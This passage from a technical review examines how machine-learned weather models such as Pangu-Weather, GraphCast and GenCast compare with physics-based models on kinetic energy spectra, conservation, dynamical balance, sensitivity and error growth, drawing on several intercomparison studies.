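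Bonavita was more doubtful about ensembles. The usual method treats each member as an equally likely and physically consistent course of the weather, but Pangu-Weather's members would be too smooth, by an amount that changes during the first day. He thought that models trained on steps of one to six hours might work better, with terms in the loss that keep the spectra realistic. By the 2024 workshop he was also recommending terms for conservation laws and physical balances, though he warned that they would worsen the usual scores, such as root-mean-square error. As an alternative, he proposed building learned components into physics-based models and data assimilation, which the learned models still depended on for their training data and starting states.

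## Two comparisons across models over a full year

Bonavita's tests drew mostly on one winter of Pangu-Weather forecasts. Two studies from 2026 each cover a full year and several models. Kasteleyn and colleagues applied PhysMetrics.Weather, their set of physical tests, to forecasts for 2020 by Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, two other models and HRES. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts for 2024 that national weather services made with their own models. Neither study includes FourCastNet.

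PhysMetrics.Weather uses ten-day forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public archive, with one starting at 00 UTC on each of the 366 days of 2020. The two additional models are FuXi, a learned model from Fudan University, and NeuralGCM, a Google hybrid model that uses a physics-based solver for the large-scale flow. The tests measure how much fine detail the forecasts contain, whether they conserve mass and energy, and whether their variables balance.

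### Energy at short wavelengths

Kasteleyn and colleagues averaged the spectra of the 500 hPa wind over the year and compared them with ERA5's. The table gives each model's effective resolution in kilometres, based on their threshold of half ERA5's energy.

| | 12 hours | 120 hours | 240 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |
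| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| HRES | 111.5 | 111.5 | 111.5 |

The 111.5 km for HRES is the shortest wavelength tested. Kasteleyn and colleagues call it the native resolution of the 0.25-degree grid, but it is the Earth's circumference divided by 359, the highest wavenumber in their analysis. The grid can represent waves half as long. HRES kept at least half of ERA5's energy at every wavelength tested, so the wavelength at which it drops below half must be shorter than 111.5 km. The 315 km for NeuralGCM is likewise the shortest wavelength tested for its coarser 0.7-degree grid. NeuralGCM kept its energy for ten days at the scales it can represent, but it starts with less detail than Pangu-Weather, which at 12 hours still has half of ERA5's energy at 269 km.

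Pangu-Weather loses most of its detail by day five and little more by day ten, much as Bonavita found. GraphCast starts slightly smoother and ends with an effective resolution more than twice as coarse, as expected from training on three-day forecasts instead of one-day ones. It keeps losing detail well past day three, probably because it applies the same network at every six-hour step and its training did not limit smoothing beyond that range. By day ten, the loss extends to the scale of the smaller synoptic systems.

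The ranking depends partly on using one half as the threshold. In a sensitivity test, Kasteleyn and colleagues also located the wavelength at which each forecast had lost a tenth of its energy. The half-energy results in this test differ slightly from those in the table. At 12 hours, Pangu-Weather had lost a tenth of its energy at about 850 km and half at 276 km. Bonavita's estimate of 500 to 700 km lies between the two. At day ten, NeuralGCM had lost a tenth of its energy at 2,500 km, compared with 1,670 km for Pangu-Weather. So Pangu-Weather loses energy over a narrower range of scales than NeuralGCM, but loses much more within that range.

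FuXi's figure of 3,128 km at day ten conceals a second problem. Its energy falls below half of ERA5's at that wavelength, but at the finest scales it has too much, which Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect is noise between neighbouring grid points. Effective resolution cannot register a surplus, so they add two measures that cover the whole spectrum:

residual = √[ (1/(K+1)) Σ (log E_forecast(k) − log E_ERA5(k))² ],

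divergence = Σ | C_forecast(k) − C_ERA5(k) |,

where K is the highest wavenumber, both sums run over all k up to K, and C(k) is the share of the total energy at wavenumbers up to k. The residual penalises a doubling of energy as heavily as a halving. The spectral divergence, which has nothing to do with the divergence of the wind, measures how far energy would have to move along the spectrum to turn one curve into the other. At day ten the residual was 2.6 for FuXi, 2.4 for GraphCast, 2.0 for Pangu-Weather and 0.3 for NeuralGCM, and the models came in the same order on spectral divergence. NeuralGCM's scores leave out wavelengths shorter than 315 km, which is where Pangu-Weather and GraphCast do worst.

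HRES had a residual of 0.7, mostly because it contains more fine detail than ERA5. When Kasteleyn and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analyses, which are also more detailed, the HRES residual fell to 0.15, while GraphCast's rose to 3.0 and Pangu-Weather's to 2.6. At 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, both learned models kept more detail than at 500 hPa. Their effective resolutions there at day ten were 389 km for Pangu-Weather and 817 km for GraphCast.

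### Which winds Pangu-Weather loses

Spectra averaged over a year show how much energy is missing but not which kind of motion has lost it. *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined this question in a single eleven-day Pangu-Weather forecast starting on 10 July 2021. It compared the forecast with ERA5 and with two runs of MPAS, a physics-based model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, on grids of 30 and 15 km. All three forecasts started from ERA5.

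At 850 and 300 hPa, Pangu-Weather's energy matched ERA5's at wavelengths longer than about 1,000 km and was lower at shorter wavelengths. At 100 hPa, in the lower stratosphere, it was lower at wavelengths shorter than about 2,000 km. These results come from one summer forecast, which could not alone establish that smoothing is greater at higher altitudes, but the year-long results also show more smoothing at 500 hPa than at 850 hPa. Pangu-Weather nevertheless had smaller errors in 500 hPa height than either MPAS run for the first eight days.

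Li and colleagues then split the wind into its rotational and divergent parts. At wavenumber 100, a wavelength of about 400 km, Pangu-Weather held these fractions of ERA5's energy:

| | Rotational wind | Divergent wind |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hPa | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 100 hPa | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Bonavita's results don't settle whether Pangu-Weather's low ratio of divergence to vorticity merely reflects its smoothness, but these fractions help answer that question. If smoothing weakened all motions of a given wavelength equally, the two fractions would be the same. They are nearly the same at 100 hPa, but at 300 hPa the rotational wind has about three quarters of its proper strength (the square root of 0.56) and the divergent wind only half. Pangu-Weather therefore suppresses divergence in the upper troposphere more than its overall loss of energy would imply. Bonavita expected training on average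 error to have this effect.

The same forecast helps to show which wavelengths account for the weak ascent that Bonavita found. Li and colleagues also derived vertical motion from the horizontal winds. At wavelengths above about 2,000 km, Pangu-Weather's vertical motion was closer to ERA5's than either MPAS run's was, but at shorter wavelengths it was too weak. Pangu-Weather has only 13 pressure levels, which might distort the calculation, so they repeated it with ERA5 winds on the same levels. Using fewer levels made small-scale vertical motion stronger, so the method, if anything, understates Pangu-Weather's deficit. The spectrum also had two peaks, near wavenumbers 300 and 500, which Li and colleagues regard as artefacts. These are another sign of the small-scale noise that Bonavita noticed in Hurricane Lee.

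Atmospheric motions also pass energy from one scale to another. If T(n) is the rate at which this exchange adds energy at wavenumber n, the flux past wavenumber k is

Π(k) = Σ T(n), summed over all n ≥ k,

and a positive value means that energy is moving to smaller scales. Li and colleagues calculated it for a layer of the upper troposphere, leaving out the terms that involve vertical motion because they did not trust the derived values enough. At wavenumber 40 the flux in Pangu-Weather was almost the same as in ERA5. At wavenumber 100 it was 0.038 watts per square metre, compared with 0.064 in ERA5, and beyond wavenumber 200 it was close to zero.

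Li and colleagues consider the weak flux one of the main reasons for the missing energy, and they also suggest that the loss function filtered out mesoscale information during training. The loss function is the more likely cause. The flux is calculated from Pangu-Weather's finished wind maps, and maps that lack fine detail will give a weak flux whatever removed the detail. A weak flux would be a natural explanation in a physics-based model, where the equations move energy from scale to scale at every time step, but Pangu-Weather has no such calculation.

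The exact fractions are less certain than the shortfall, because researchers do not know how much mesoscale energy the real atmosphere holds. NOAA's *New research challenges long-held belief about kinetic energy spectrum in the troposphere* describes work by Jih-Wang Aaron Wang and Prashant Sardeshmukh, who found that reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather such as ERA5) disagree widely. They also found that mesoscale energy in the US forecast model depended strongly on how the model treated tropical thunderstorms and damping. A different reference would change the fractions of 0.25 and 0.56, but Pangu-Weather would still have less energy than the dataset it was trained on.

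### Conservation of mass, water and energy

Blurring a map need not change its total, so a smooth forecast could conserve mass perfectly. Conservation is therefore a separate test. Kasteleyn and colleagues compute three global totals:

dry air = Σ A (p_s/g − W),

water = Σ A W,

energy = Σ (A/g) ∫ (c_p T + Φ_s + L_v q + ½|V|²) dp.

Here A is the area of a grid cell, p_s the surface pressure, g gravity and W the mass of water vapour above each square metre. The terms in the energy integral stand for heat, the potential energy of the ground's elevation, the latent heat stored in vapour, and the energy of the wind. The table gives the drifts over ten days as percentages of the starting value per day, with those for water and energy measured relative to ERA5's:

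| Per cent per day | Dry air | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.270 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.185 | −0.0023 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.018 | +0.0029 |
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.101 | −0.0101 |

GraphCast loses about 0.03 per cent of its dry air over ten days. That lowers the average surface pressure by 0.3 hPa, equivalent to removing about 1.6 trillion tonnes of air. Pangu-Weather gains nearly as much dry air. The drifts in water are proportionally much larger. By day ten, Pangu-Weather's atmosphere has dried by about 2.7 per cent relative to ERA5's, and GraphCast's has become about 1.8 per cent moister.

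HRES also conserves water and energy poorly. It loses water at more than a third of Pangu-Weather's rate, and energy over four times as fast as GraphCast. If all the lost energy were heat, the atmosphere would cool over ten days by nearly half a degree Celsius in Pangu-Weather and by about a quarter of a degree in HRES. Kasteleyn and colleagues point out that forecasting centres tune models like HRES for accuracy over days, not for long-term budgets. The dry-air results for the learned models and HRES differ by a factor of about ten, but the energy results don't clearly separate the two groups.

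Some of these scores use surface pressures that the models did not forecast directly. NeuralGCM's archived forecasts contain no surface pressure, so Kasteleyn and colleagues substituted ERA5's, and the model's near-perfect dry-air score therefore largely reflects ERA5. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecast sea-level pressure, which has to be converted to surface pressure using a standard temperature profile. When Kasteleyn and colleagues tried this conversion on HRES, the apparent drift in the first 12 hours rose from 0.0004 to 0.0144 per cent per day, but the ten-day value did not change, so the ten-day figures are more trustworthy. FuXi has no conservation scores because its archived forecasts lack humidity.

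McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found a related sign of drift in the 2024 forecasts. Temperatures at 500 hPa became progressively too cold in most of the weather services' learned models. They suspect the cause is a mismatch between ERA5 and the more recent analyses that the services used for a final stage of training. That would not explain a cold drift in Pangu-Weather, whose developers trained it on ERA5 alone.

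### Balance with the pressure field and with gravity

PhysMetrics.Weather tests geostrophic balance by calculating how far the forecast wind V departs from the geostrophic wind V_g, then subtracting the same quantity for ERA5:

geostrophic excess = RMS(V − V_g) in the forecast − RMS(V − V_g) in ERA5,

where RMS is the root mean square over the globe outside a band within 10 degrees of the equator. The hydrostatic test has the same form. In hydrostatic balance, the pressure of the air supports the weight of the air above it, so the thickness of a layer depends on its temperature:

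Φ_500 − Φ_850 = R_d T_v ln(850/500),

where R_d is the gas constant for dry air and T_v is the layer's mean temperature with a small correction for moisture. The hydrostatic excess is the forecast's RMS mismatch between the two sides, minus ERA5's. For both tests the ideal score is zero.

| | Geostrophic excess, day 5 (m/s) | Geostrophic excess, day 10 (m/s) | Hydrostatic excess, day 5 (m²/s²) | Hydrostatic excess, day 10 (m²/s²) |
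|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | +1.74 | +1.76 | −11.2 | −12.3 |
| GraphCast | +0.40 | +2.08 | −17.7 | −19.5 |
| FuXi | +16.65 | +28.79 | −13.7 | −33.6 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.52 | −0.50 | −10.5 | −11.9 |
| HRES | +0.10 | +0.17 | −4.4 | −1.7 |

By day ten, FuXi's winds are clearly out of balance with its heights, probably in part because its height field is noisy. Kasteleyn and colleagues conclude that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, by contrast, follow the reference data. These scores show slightly too much imbalance in Pangu-Weather, whereas Bonavita, who was much more critical, found the opposite error, too little ageostrophic wind.

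The two results can both be right because the calculations differ. Bonavita compared the average strengths of the geostrophic and ageostrophic winds, while the geostrophic excess combines all scales into a single error, so a shortage of real imbalance can cancel a surplus of false imbalance. For example, an atmosphere with ageostrophic winds of 2 metres per second at large scales and 2 at small scales has a total of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. A forecast that erased the small-scale part would have a total of 2.0, an excess of −0.8. If noise in its heights also created false geostrophic winds of 2 metres per second, the total would return to 2.8 and the excess to zero, even though the forecast had kept none of the original small-scale imbalance. GraphCast's excess rises from −0.25 at 12 hours through zero to +2.08 at day ten, so its good score near the middle of the forecast may be partly due to this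 kind of cancellation.

The effect of a height error also depends on latitude, because the geostrophic formula divides by f. At 10 degrees, f is only a quarter of its value at 45 degrees, so the same error in the height field creates four times as much false wind. The squared score probably depends heavily on the low latitudes, where geostrophic balance is weakest, and would change little if a model lost the imbalance around a mid-latitude front. The score is good evidence that in both Pangu-Weather and GraphCast the winds stay roughly consistent with the heights over ten days, but weak evidence about fronts and cyclone cores.

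All the hydrostatic scores are negative, meaning that every model fits the thickness equation better than ERA5 does. Kasteleyn and colleagues count this as a fault. ERA5's mismatch comes mainly from interpolation between levels and from data assimilation, and only slightly from real upward acceleration of the air. A temperature profile with a sharp kink, such as a shallow warm layer over cold air, is hard to summarise by one layer-mean temperature calculated from a few levels, so smoothing away the kink improves the fit. A forecast closer to balance than ERA5 has therefore probably lost vertical or horizontal detail, just as a forecast with too little ageostrophic wind has.

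The fault is small. GraphCast's value of −19.5 corresponds to 2 metres in the thickness of a layer about 4 km deep, or 0.13 degrees Celsius in its mean temperature. The fault is also not limited to purely learned models, since NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale flow, scores about the same as Pangu-Weather. In a further test, of how fast temperature falls with height, all the models produced realistic distributions except for some errors in the southern mid-latitudes at day ten.

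Kasteleyn and colleagues also checked whether Pangu-Weather's physical scores were worse on days when its ordinary errors were larger. The relation was weak, with error explaining at most about a fifth of the day-to-day variation in any physical measure and usually less than a tenth. A low error on a given day therefore does not show that the forecast is physically consistent.

### Learned models from six weather centres

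The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP) is a World Meteorological Organization initiative to which eleven institutions have contributed ten physics-based models, six learned ones and three hybrids. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, including Bonavita, first described its results in April 2026 and revised them in July. Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, starting every three days through 2024, which was chosen because it falls after the training periods of most learned models. The centres start one set of forecasts from their own analyses and another from ECMWF's, to separate the quality of a model from the quality of its starting data.

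The learned models come from China, Canada, Germany, Japan, the United States and ECMWF. The Canadian, Japanese and US models are versions of GraphCast that those countries' weather services retrained. WP-MIP therefore tests GraphCast's design, but not the original network.

To compare detail, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues calculated an amplitude ratio from the wind spectra at 250 hPa:

γ(k) = √[ (1/N) Σ E_f(i, k) / E_a(i, k) ],

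where E_f(i, k) is the energy of forecast i at wavenumber k, E_a(i, k) is the energy of the ECMWF analysis for the same time, and the sum runs over all N forecasts. A value of 1 means realistic strength. Because of the square root, a forecast with half the proper energy has a γ of 0.71, and one with a γ of 0.5 has only a quarter. The measure is also stricter than the comparison with ERA5 in PhysMetrics.Weather, since the operational analyses hold more fine detail.

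At day ten, all six learned models had significant energy deficits above wavenumber 20 (wavelengths shorter than about 2,000 km). Most of the physics-based models kept the expected spectrum, though solving the equations of physics does not guarantee this. The Brazilian model was the only physics-based one with strong damping, which covered a wide range of scales and which McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute to excessive numerical dissipation.

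The differences between the learned models follow the length of the forecasts used in training. The Chinese model, whose last stage of training used forecasts out to day ten, was the least realistic. It had lost significant energy from wavenumber 5, a wavelength of about 8,000 km, which is larger than any single weather system. Its forecasts resemble an ensemble mean, and after day seven it had the lowest errors in 500 hPa temperature of all the learned models, so it would rank first on the usual score.

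The German weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst, trained its model only on single three-hour steps. Of the six models, it kept the most energy over a broad range of scales, and its errors grew fastest. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues think the short training range is the main reason for its more energetic forecasts. They also credit its 13 km grid, about half the spacing of the others, and a more detailed training dataset called ICON-DREAM. Because the model differs from the others in all three ways, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The Chinese model supports their emphasis on training range, because it has the same grid spacing and ERA5 training data as most of the other entries and still lost far more energy.

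An independent test on fewer dates extends the pattern to FourCastNet's successors. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten learned models, including Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the spherical version of FourCastNet, from 30 starting dates spread over the four seasons. Every model trained on squared error lost energy at short wavelengths, and this energy loss grew with the unpredictable share of the variance, as the double-penalty argument implies. Garg and colleagues conclude that the loss function, training procedure and data now matter more than network design.

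All six learned models in WP-MIP minimise squared error, so its results do not apply to newer ensemble models, whose training rewards a realistic range of outcomes. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four of these in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*: GenCast from Google DeepMind, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. They ran or obtained 50 forecasts from each for one starting date, 26 June 2021. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at 500 hPa, but the NeuralGCM ensemble had too little at the mesoscale.

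The amounts of energy were realistic, but they changed unrealistically during the forecast. By 108 hours into the forecast, the physics-based IFS ensemble had lost energy at short wavelengths and gained it at the largest scales. The learned models behaved similarly below about wavenumber 50 but differed substantially above it, and energy built up at short wavelengths in GenCast and AIFS-ENS. Both create their different forecasts from random noise that is independent from point to point, whereas FourCastNet 3 uses noise with smooth patterns. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article on a Springer Nature research site, reports that GenCast's energy at scales below about 400 km drifts upwards until its spectrum resembles that of white noise.

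Chen and colleagues interpret the changes as a failure to transfer energy towards larger scales. Their method compares each spectrum with the initial one, so it cannot distinguish energy that moved between scales from energy that the model added or removed at one scale. The study is also much narrower than the year-long comparisons, with a single starting date and a 1-degree grid. Still, GenCast's build-up of energy at short wavelengths means that part of its apparently realistic detail is probably noise.

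## Experiments with altered starting conditions

Researchers test how learned models respond to changes in their starting state. Pangu-Weather responds much as theory predicts to a large disturbance, such as a whole low-pressure system. But when the disturbance is far smaller than any measurement error, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and GraphCast all respond differently from physics-based models. This difference hardly affects today's forecasts, but it limits what scientists can learn from the three learned models.

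### Large disturbances in Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, placed one local disturbance at a time in an otherwise unchanging atmosphere. As background they used the average weather of a season. Pangu-Weather would normally alter this average, so they subtracted that alteration at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

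Here N is Pangu-Weather, x the state of the atmosphere, x̄ the seasonal average and f an added source of heat, which is zero in three of the four experiments. If x equals x̄ and f is zero, the right-hand side reduces to x̄ and the state stays the same, so any change must come from the disturbance.

A seasonal average is smoother than any state in the training data, so the model had no close match to copy. Nothing in its training limited how fast an influence could spread, whereas winds and waves in the real atmosphere carry influences at finite speeds. In all four experiments, a local disturbance spread outwards from its source, although Hakim and Masanam had expected it to set off an immediate response around the globe.

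In the first experiment, Hakim and Masanam warmed the tropical air around 120°E in Pangu-Weather by 0.1 degrees Celsius a day, using the average northern winter as the background state. The standard theory, developed by Taroh Matsuno and Adrian Gill, predicts winds along the equator that converge on the heating and a pair of cyclonic circulations on its western side, one in each hemisphere. Waves should also travel from the tropics to higher latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced all of these. The waves grew between days 5 and 20, and by day 20 they had changed the height of the 500 hPa surface by more than 100 metres in places. They were stronger in the winter hemisphere, as expected. Hakim and Masanam did not run a physics-based model with the same heating, so they could not check whether 100 metres is the right amount.

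The second disturbance was a trough of low pressure about 5 km up, at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. In theory, such a trough makes a surface low form to its east, and the low deepens and lines up vertically with the trough as the storm matures. The disturbance should also spread downstream as a group of waves, faster than any single trough moves. In Pangu-Weather, a surface low appeared east of the trough by day two and lay almost beneath it by day four, when the leading wave had reached western North America. Smaller lows with warm cores developed in the cold air behind the main storm, much like the polar lows that form over the North Pacific in winter. When Hakim and Masanam repeated the experiment with average summer conditions, the storm was much weaker and no polar lows appeared.

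The third experiment tested balance by lowering the 500 hPa height by 100 metres over one area at 40°N and leaving the winds, the temperatures and every other level unchanged. Air should accelerate towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should turn it to the right until it flows around the low. The low should weaken as its potential energy becomes kinetic energy.

| Time | Greatest height deficit | Added wind |
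|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | None |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, still inward but turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

The model's timing of six hours is plausible. Freely moving air at 40°N turns through a quarter of a circle in a little under five hours, and the Foucault pendulum that Hakim and Masanam use for comparison takes nine. For a low centred on the equator, where the turning effect of the Earth's rotation vanishes, the air flowed straight towards the centre and turned more slowly, in opposite directions on either side of the equator. Signals also travelled along the equator at about 20 metres per second, a typical speed for tropical gravity waves (waves in which buoyancy pushes displaced air back).

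Air flowing into a low is divergent wind, the component that both Bonavita and Li and colleagues found too weak in Pangu-Weather's ordinary forecasts. The adjustment experiment shows that the model can produce this wind when the pressure pattern should cause it. But Hakim and Masanam used the one-, three- and six-hour networks in this experiment, while long forecasts rely mostly on the 24-hour network. They also found that the wind's rate of change jumped abruptly when the model switched networks.

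In their last experiment, Hakim and Masanam added weak lows to average July to September conditions in the tropical Atlantic. Theory and observation suggest that a low needs moisture and some minimum strength to become a hurricane, and that stronger storms drift further poleward. In Pangu-Weather, lows with a pressure deficit below about 5 hPa did not intensify, while deeper ones intensified rapidly and took more northerly tracks. When Hakim and Masanam reran a low that had intensified, with all the water vapour removed from its starting state, it decayed. Pangu-Weather has no equation for the heat that condensation releases, so it must have learned this dependence on moisture from the data.

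The adjustment and dry-air experiments are the best evidence that the model has learned dynamics, because their starting states are unlike anything in its training data. The cyclone and moist hurricane experiments are weaker evidence, because Hakim and Masanam built those disturbances from the pattern of wind, temperature and humidity that usually accompanies a low at that location. The model may therefore have reproduced the growth of familiar storms from their early stages. Hakim and Masanam also judged all four results by their general agreement with earlier research, and that agreement is at scales of many hundreds of kilometres, where other tests had already shown the learned models to be reasonably well balanced.

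### Cyclone Xynthia and the sensitivity of forecasts

Researchers can also calculate which change in the starting state would affect a forecast most. If K is a forecast quantity, such as the wind energy over a region, its sensitivity to the starting state X is the gradient ∂K/∂X. In a physics-based model, computing this gradient requires an adjoint, a separate program that traces small changes backwards through a linear approximation of the equations. The approximation usually fails after a few days. The software used to train a neural network already computes gradients, so it can calculate ∂K/∂X in minutes without a separate program.

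In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) studied Cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They used the spherical version of FourCastNet to calculate how the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. They compared the results with those James Doyle and colleagues obtained in 2014 from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model with a 45 km grid.

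In both methods, the storm depended most on moisture in a filament about 40 km wide, west of Portugal. The filament lay within an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air from the tropics. More moisture in the filament and less on either side would have strengthened the winds. The two methods also produced closely matching patterns for temperature and north–south wind, including an S-shaped band along a trough west of Portugal.

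FourCastNet's patterns were nevertheless coarser than the adjoint's and had lower peaks, even though its grid was finer. Baño-Medina and colleagues attribute the coarseness to the low effective resolution of learned models. A structure 40 km wide would in any case span less than one cell of the COAMPS grid and about two cells of FourCastNet's. The agreement therefore shows that FourCastNet had learned where moisture mattered, but provides little evidence of how well it represents structures tens of kilometres wide.

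The comparison also showed errors in how FourCastNet links variables. Its wind forecast depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical explanation for this. The forecast depended most on the height of pressure surfaces, which they also found for two typhoons. They then changed the starting state by amounts typical of analysis errors, at most about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 degree for temperature. The wind energy rose or fell by up to 70 m²/s² depending on the sign of the change, much as in the physics-based model, but the surface pressure responded less than it should. The same changes made 20 degrees of longitude farther west, outside the sensitive area, had almost no effect on the storm.

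Xynthia was in FourCastNet's training data. This is a minor weakness, since the storm made up about 0.01 per cent of the samples and the study tested relationships between variables, not forecast skill. A bigger limitation is that the two models used different starting data, variables and grids, so Baño-Medina and colleagues could only compare the patterns by eye.

Researchers are starting to use such calculations as scientific tools. CW3E (2025), the research centre in California where the study originated, proposes them for choosing where aircraft should take measurements in atmospheric rivers. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) applies the method at longer range, tracing errors in forecasts of Hurricane Ian back over 6 to 12 days, and finds that a slightly more southerly jet stream in the starting state would have improved the forecasts. For Typhoon Chanthu, *Error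 Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) presents the starting errors that grow most over five days. When larger errors were allowed, the sensitive region extended further into the middle latitudes. Adjoints are of little use for checking the results at these ranges, so the results depend on whether errors grow realistically inside the learned model.

### How tiny errors grow

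In 2007 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues described three stages by which a tiny error can spoil a global forecast. The error first grows in thunderstorms and other regions of convection, where rising moist air releases latent heat. A minute difference in temperature or humidity can change which clouds develop, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds no longer match in two forecasts that started almost identical. Next, gravity waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops carry the differences into the surroundings, where the wind and pressure adjust towards geostrophic balance. The balanced differences then grow with the ordinary highs and lows, doubling in about a day, until after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns differ.

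The fast early growth is what sets a limit to prediction. Suppose instead that an error doubled every day whatever its size. The time it would take to grow from E₀ to a ruinous size E_max would be

T = log₂(E_max / E₀) days,

so each halving of the starting error would gain another day. With good enough measurements, forecasts could extend indefinitely.

Edward Lorenz showed in 1969, with a simplified model of turbulence, why the atmosphere may not allow this. An error in eddies of size L spreads to eddies twice as large in roughly the time τ(L) that the eddies take to turn over. Where the kinetic energy spectrum follows k^(−5/3), τ is proportional to L^(2/3), so halving the size multiplies the time by 0.63. An error that starts at infinitely small scales therefore reaches size L after about

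T = τ(L) × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7 τ(L).

The sum is finite, so measuring ever smaller eddies adds less and less forecast time. Where the spectrum follows k⁻³, τ is the same at all scales and the sum grows without bound. ERA5 lacks the k^(−5/3) part of the spectrum, so this argument suggests that a network trained on it might miss the predictability limit. But the argument leaves out convection, which matters for the experiments that follow.

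Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave Pangu-Weather starting states that differed by tiny amounts. Small differences grew exponentially, so the model is chaotic in the ordinary sense, but the much faster early growth of very small differences was completely absent. These results alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the atmosphere has no limit of predictability. When the differences were as large as present-day uncertainties, Pangu-Weather's results broadly matched those of physics-based models.

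### The test of six learned models

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six learned or hybrid models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, the spherical FourCastNet, Aurora, NeuralGCM and GenCast. Selz and Craig started every forecast from 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America, and measured the results over the whole globe. ECMWF produces many slightly different versions of each analysis to estimate its uncertainty. Selz and Craig took five of these versions and shrank the differences between them to 0.1 per cent of their original size, so where the wind is normally uncertain by 1 metre per second, the starting states differed by 1 millimetre per second.

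For comparison they used ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany, with grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. The finest version computes large thunderstorms directly, while the others parameterize them. The 80 km version is about as smooth as most of the learned models, so it shows whether smoothness alone can suppress the fast growth. They gave every GenCast member the same random noise, so that only the starting states differed. (How models trained as ensembles spread their forecasts is a separate question.)

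They measured the divergence of the forecasts by the difference kinetic energy at 300 hPa, about 9 km up:

DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where the variances are taken across the five members. In the 2.5 km version of ICON, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, which means that the wind differences grew about 300-fold. From about 48 hours onwards, all the models showed similar growth, with DKE doubling roughly once a day.

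Fast growth alone might have the wrong cause, so Selz and Craig set six criteria based on the three stages. The results for FourCastNet and NeuralGCM depended on whether the models ran on a graphics processor (GPU), as is usual for neural networks, or a central processor (CPU).

| Criterion | ICON | Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast and GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
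|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in the first 12 hours | Yes | No | Yes, but weak in FourCastNet and GenCast |
| Growth where rain falls | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern unlike that of ordinary forecast uncertainty | Yes, correlation about 0.2 | No, correlation above 0.5 | Varies |
| Peak moves to small scales by 12 hours | Yes | No, to larger scales | Partly |
| Divergent wind causes most of the growth | Yes | No, 30 to 40 per cent | No |
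| Finite limit of predictability | 12 to 13 days | None | Some sign of one |

The test of the last criterion used 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of starting difference, from the full present-day uncertainty down to 0.1 per cent of it. A forecast counted as useful until DKE reached a quarter of its final level. In ICON, shrinking the differences steadily lengthened the useful forecast at first, but the gains dwindled below about 10 per cent of present-day uncertainty. The 2.5 km version needed too much computing to be included. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the gains did not shrink. GraphCast reached a limit of about 15 days on a GPU and 17 on a CPU, and NeuralGCM reached about 17 on a GPU.

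The other criteria suggest that this growth in GraphCast came from numerical noise, although it resembles the butterfly effect. The early differences between forecasts were spread evenly over the map instead of clustering in areas of rain. At small scales they stopped growing within 12 hours, at a level at least ten times too low. Growth from a physical cause would have continued, because the difference between two unrelated forecasts should have twice the energy of either one.

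The noise probably comes from rounding. On GPUs the models calculate with fewer digits, and the rounding errors can exceed the differences that Selz and Craig inserted. GPUs can also give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM to a CPU, the fast growth disappeared. In GraphCast the differences shrank by a factor of about five, while changing the processor had no effect on Pangu-Weather. The noise still affects the longer forecast, because a little of it is at large scales and grows there as usual. It can produce a finite limit to predictability without any contribution from thunderstorms.

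The study uses only one starting date, which is a weak basis for exact growth rates. Another date would be unlikely to reverse the contrast with ICON, however, because it spans several orders of magnitude and many weather regimes around the globe.

### Why the fast growth is missing

Selz and Craig's later results count against an explanation they had raised in 2023, that the learned models respond unrealistically to small initial differences because their forecasts are too smooth. The 80 km version of ICON was about as smooth as the learned models but still met all six criteria, at least qualitatively, because its convection formula responds to small differences even though its grid is too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. GenCast did not meet the criteria, despite having a much more realistic spectrum than the other learned models.

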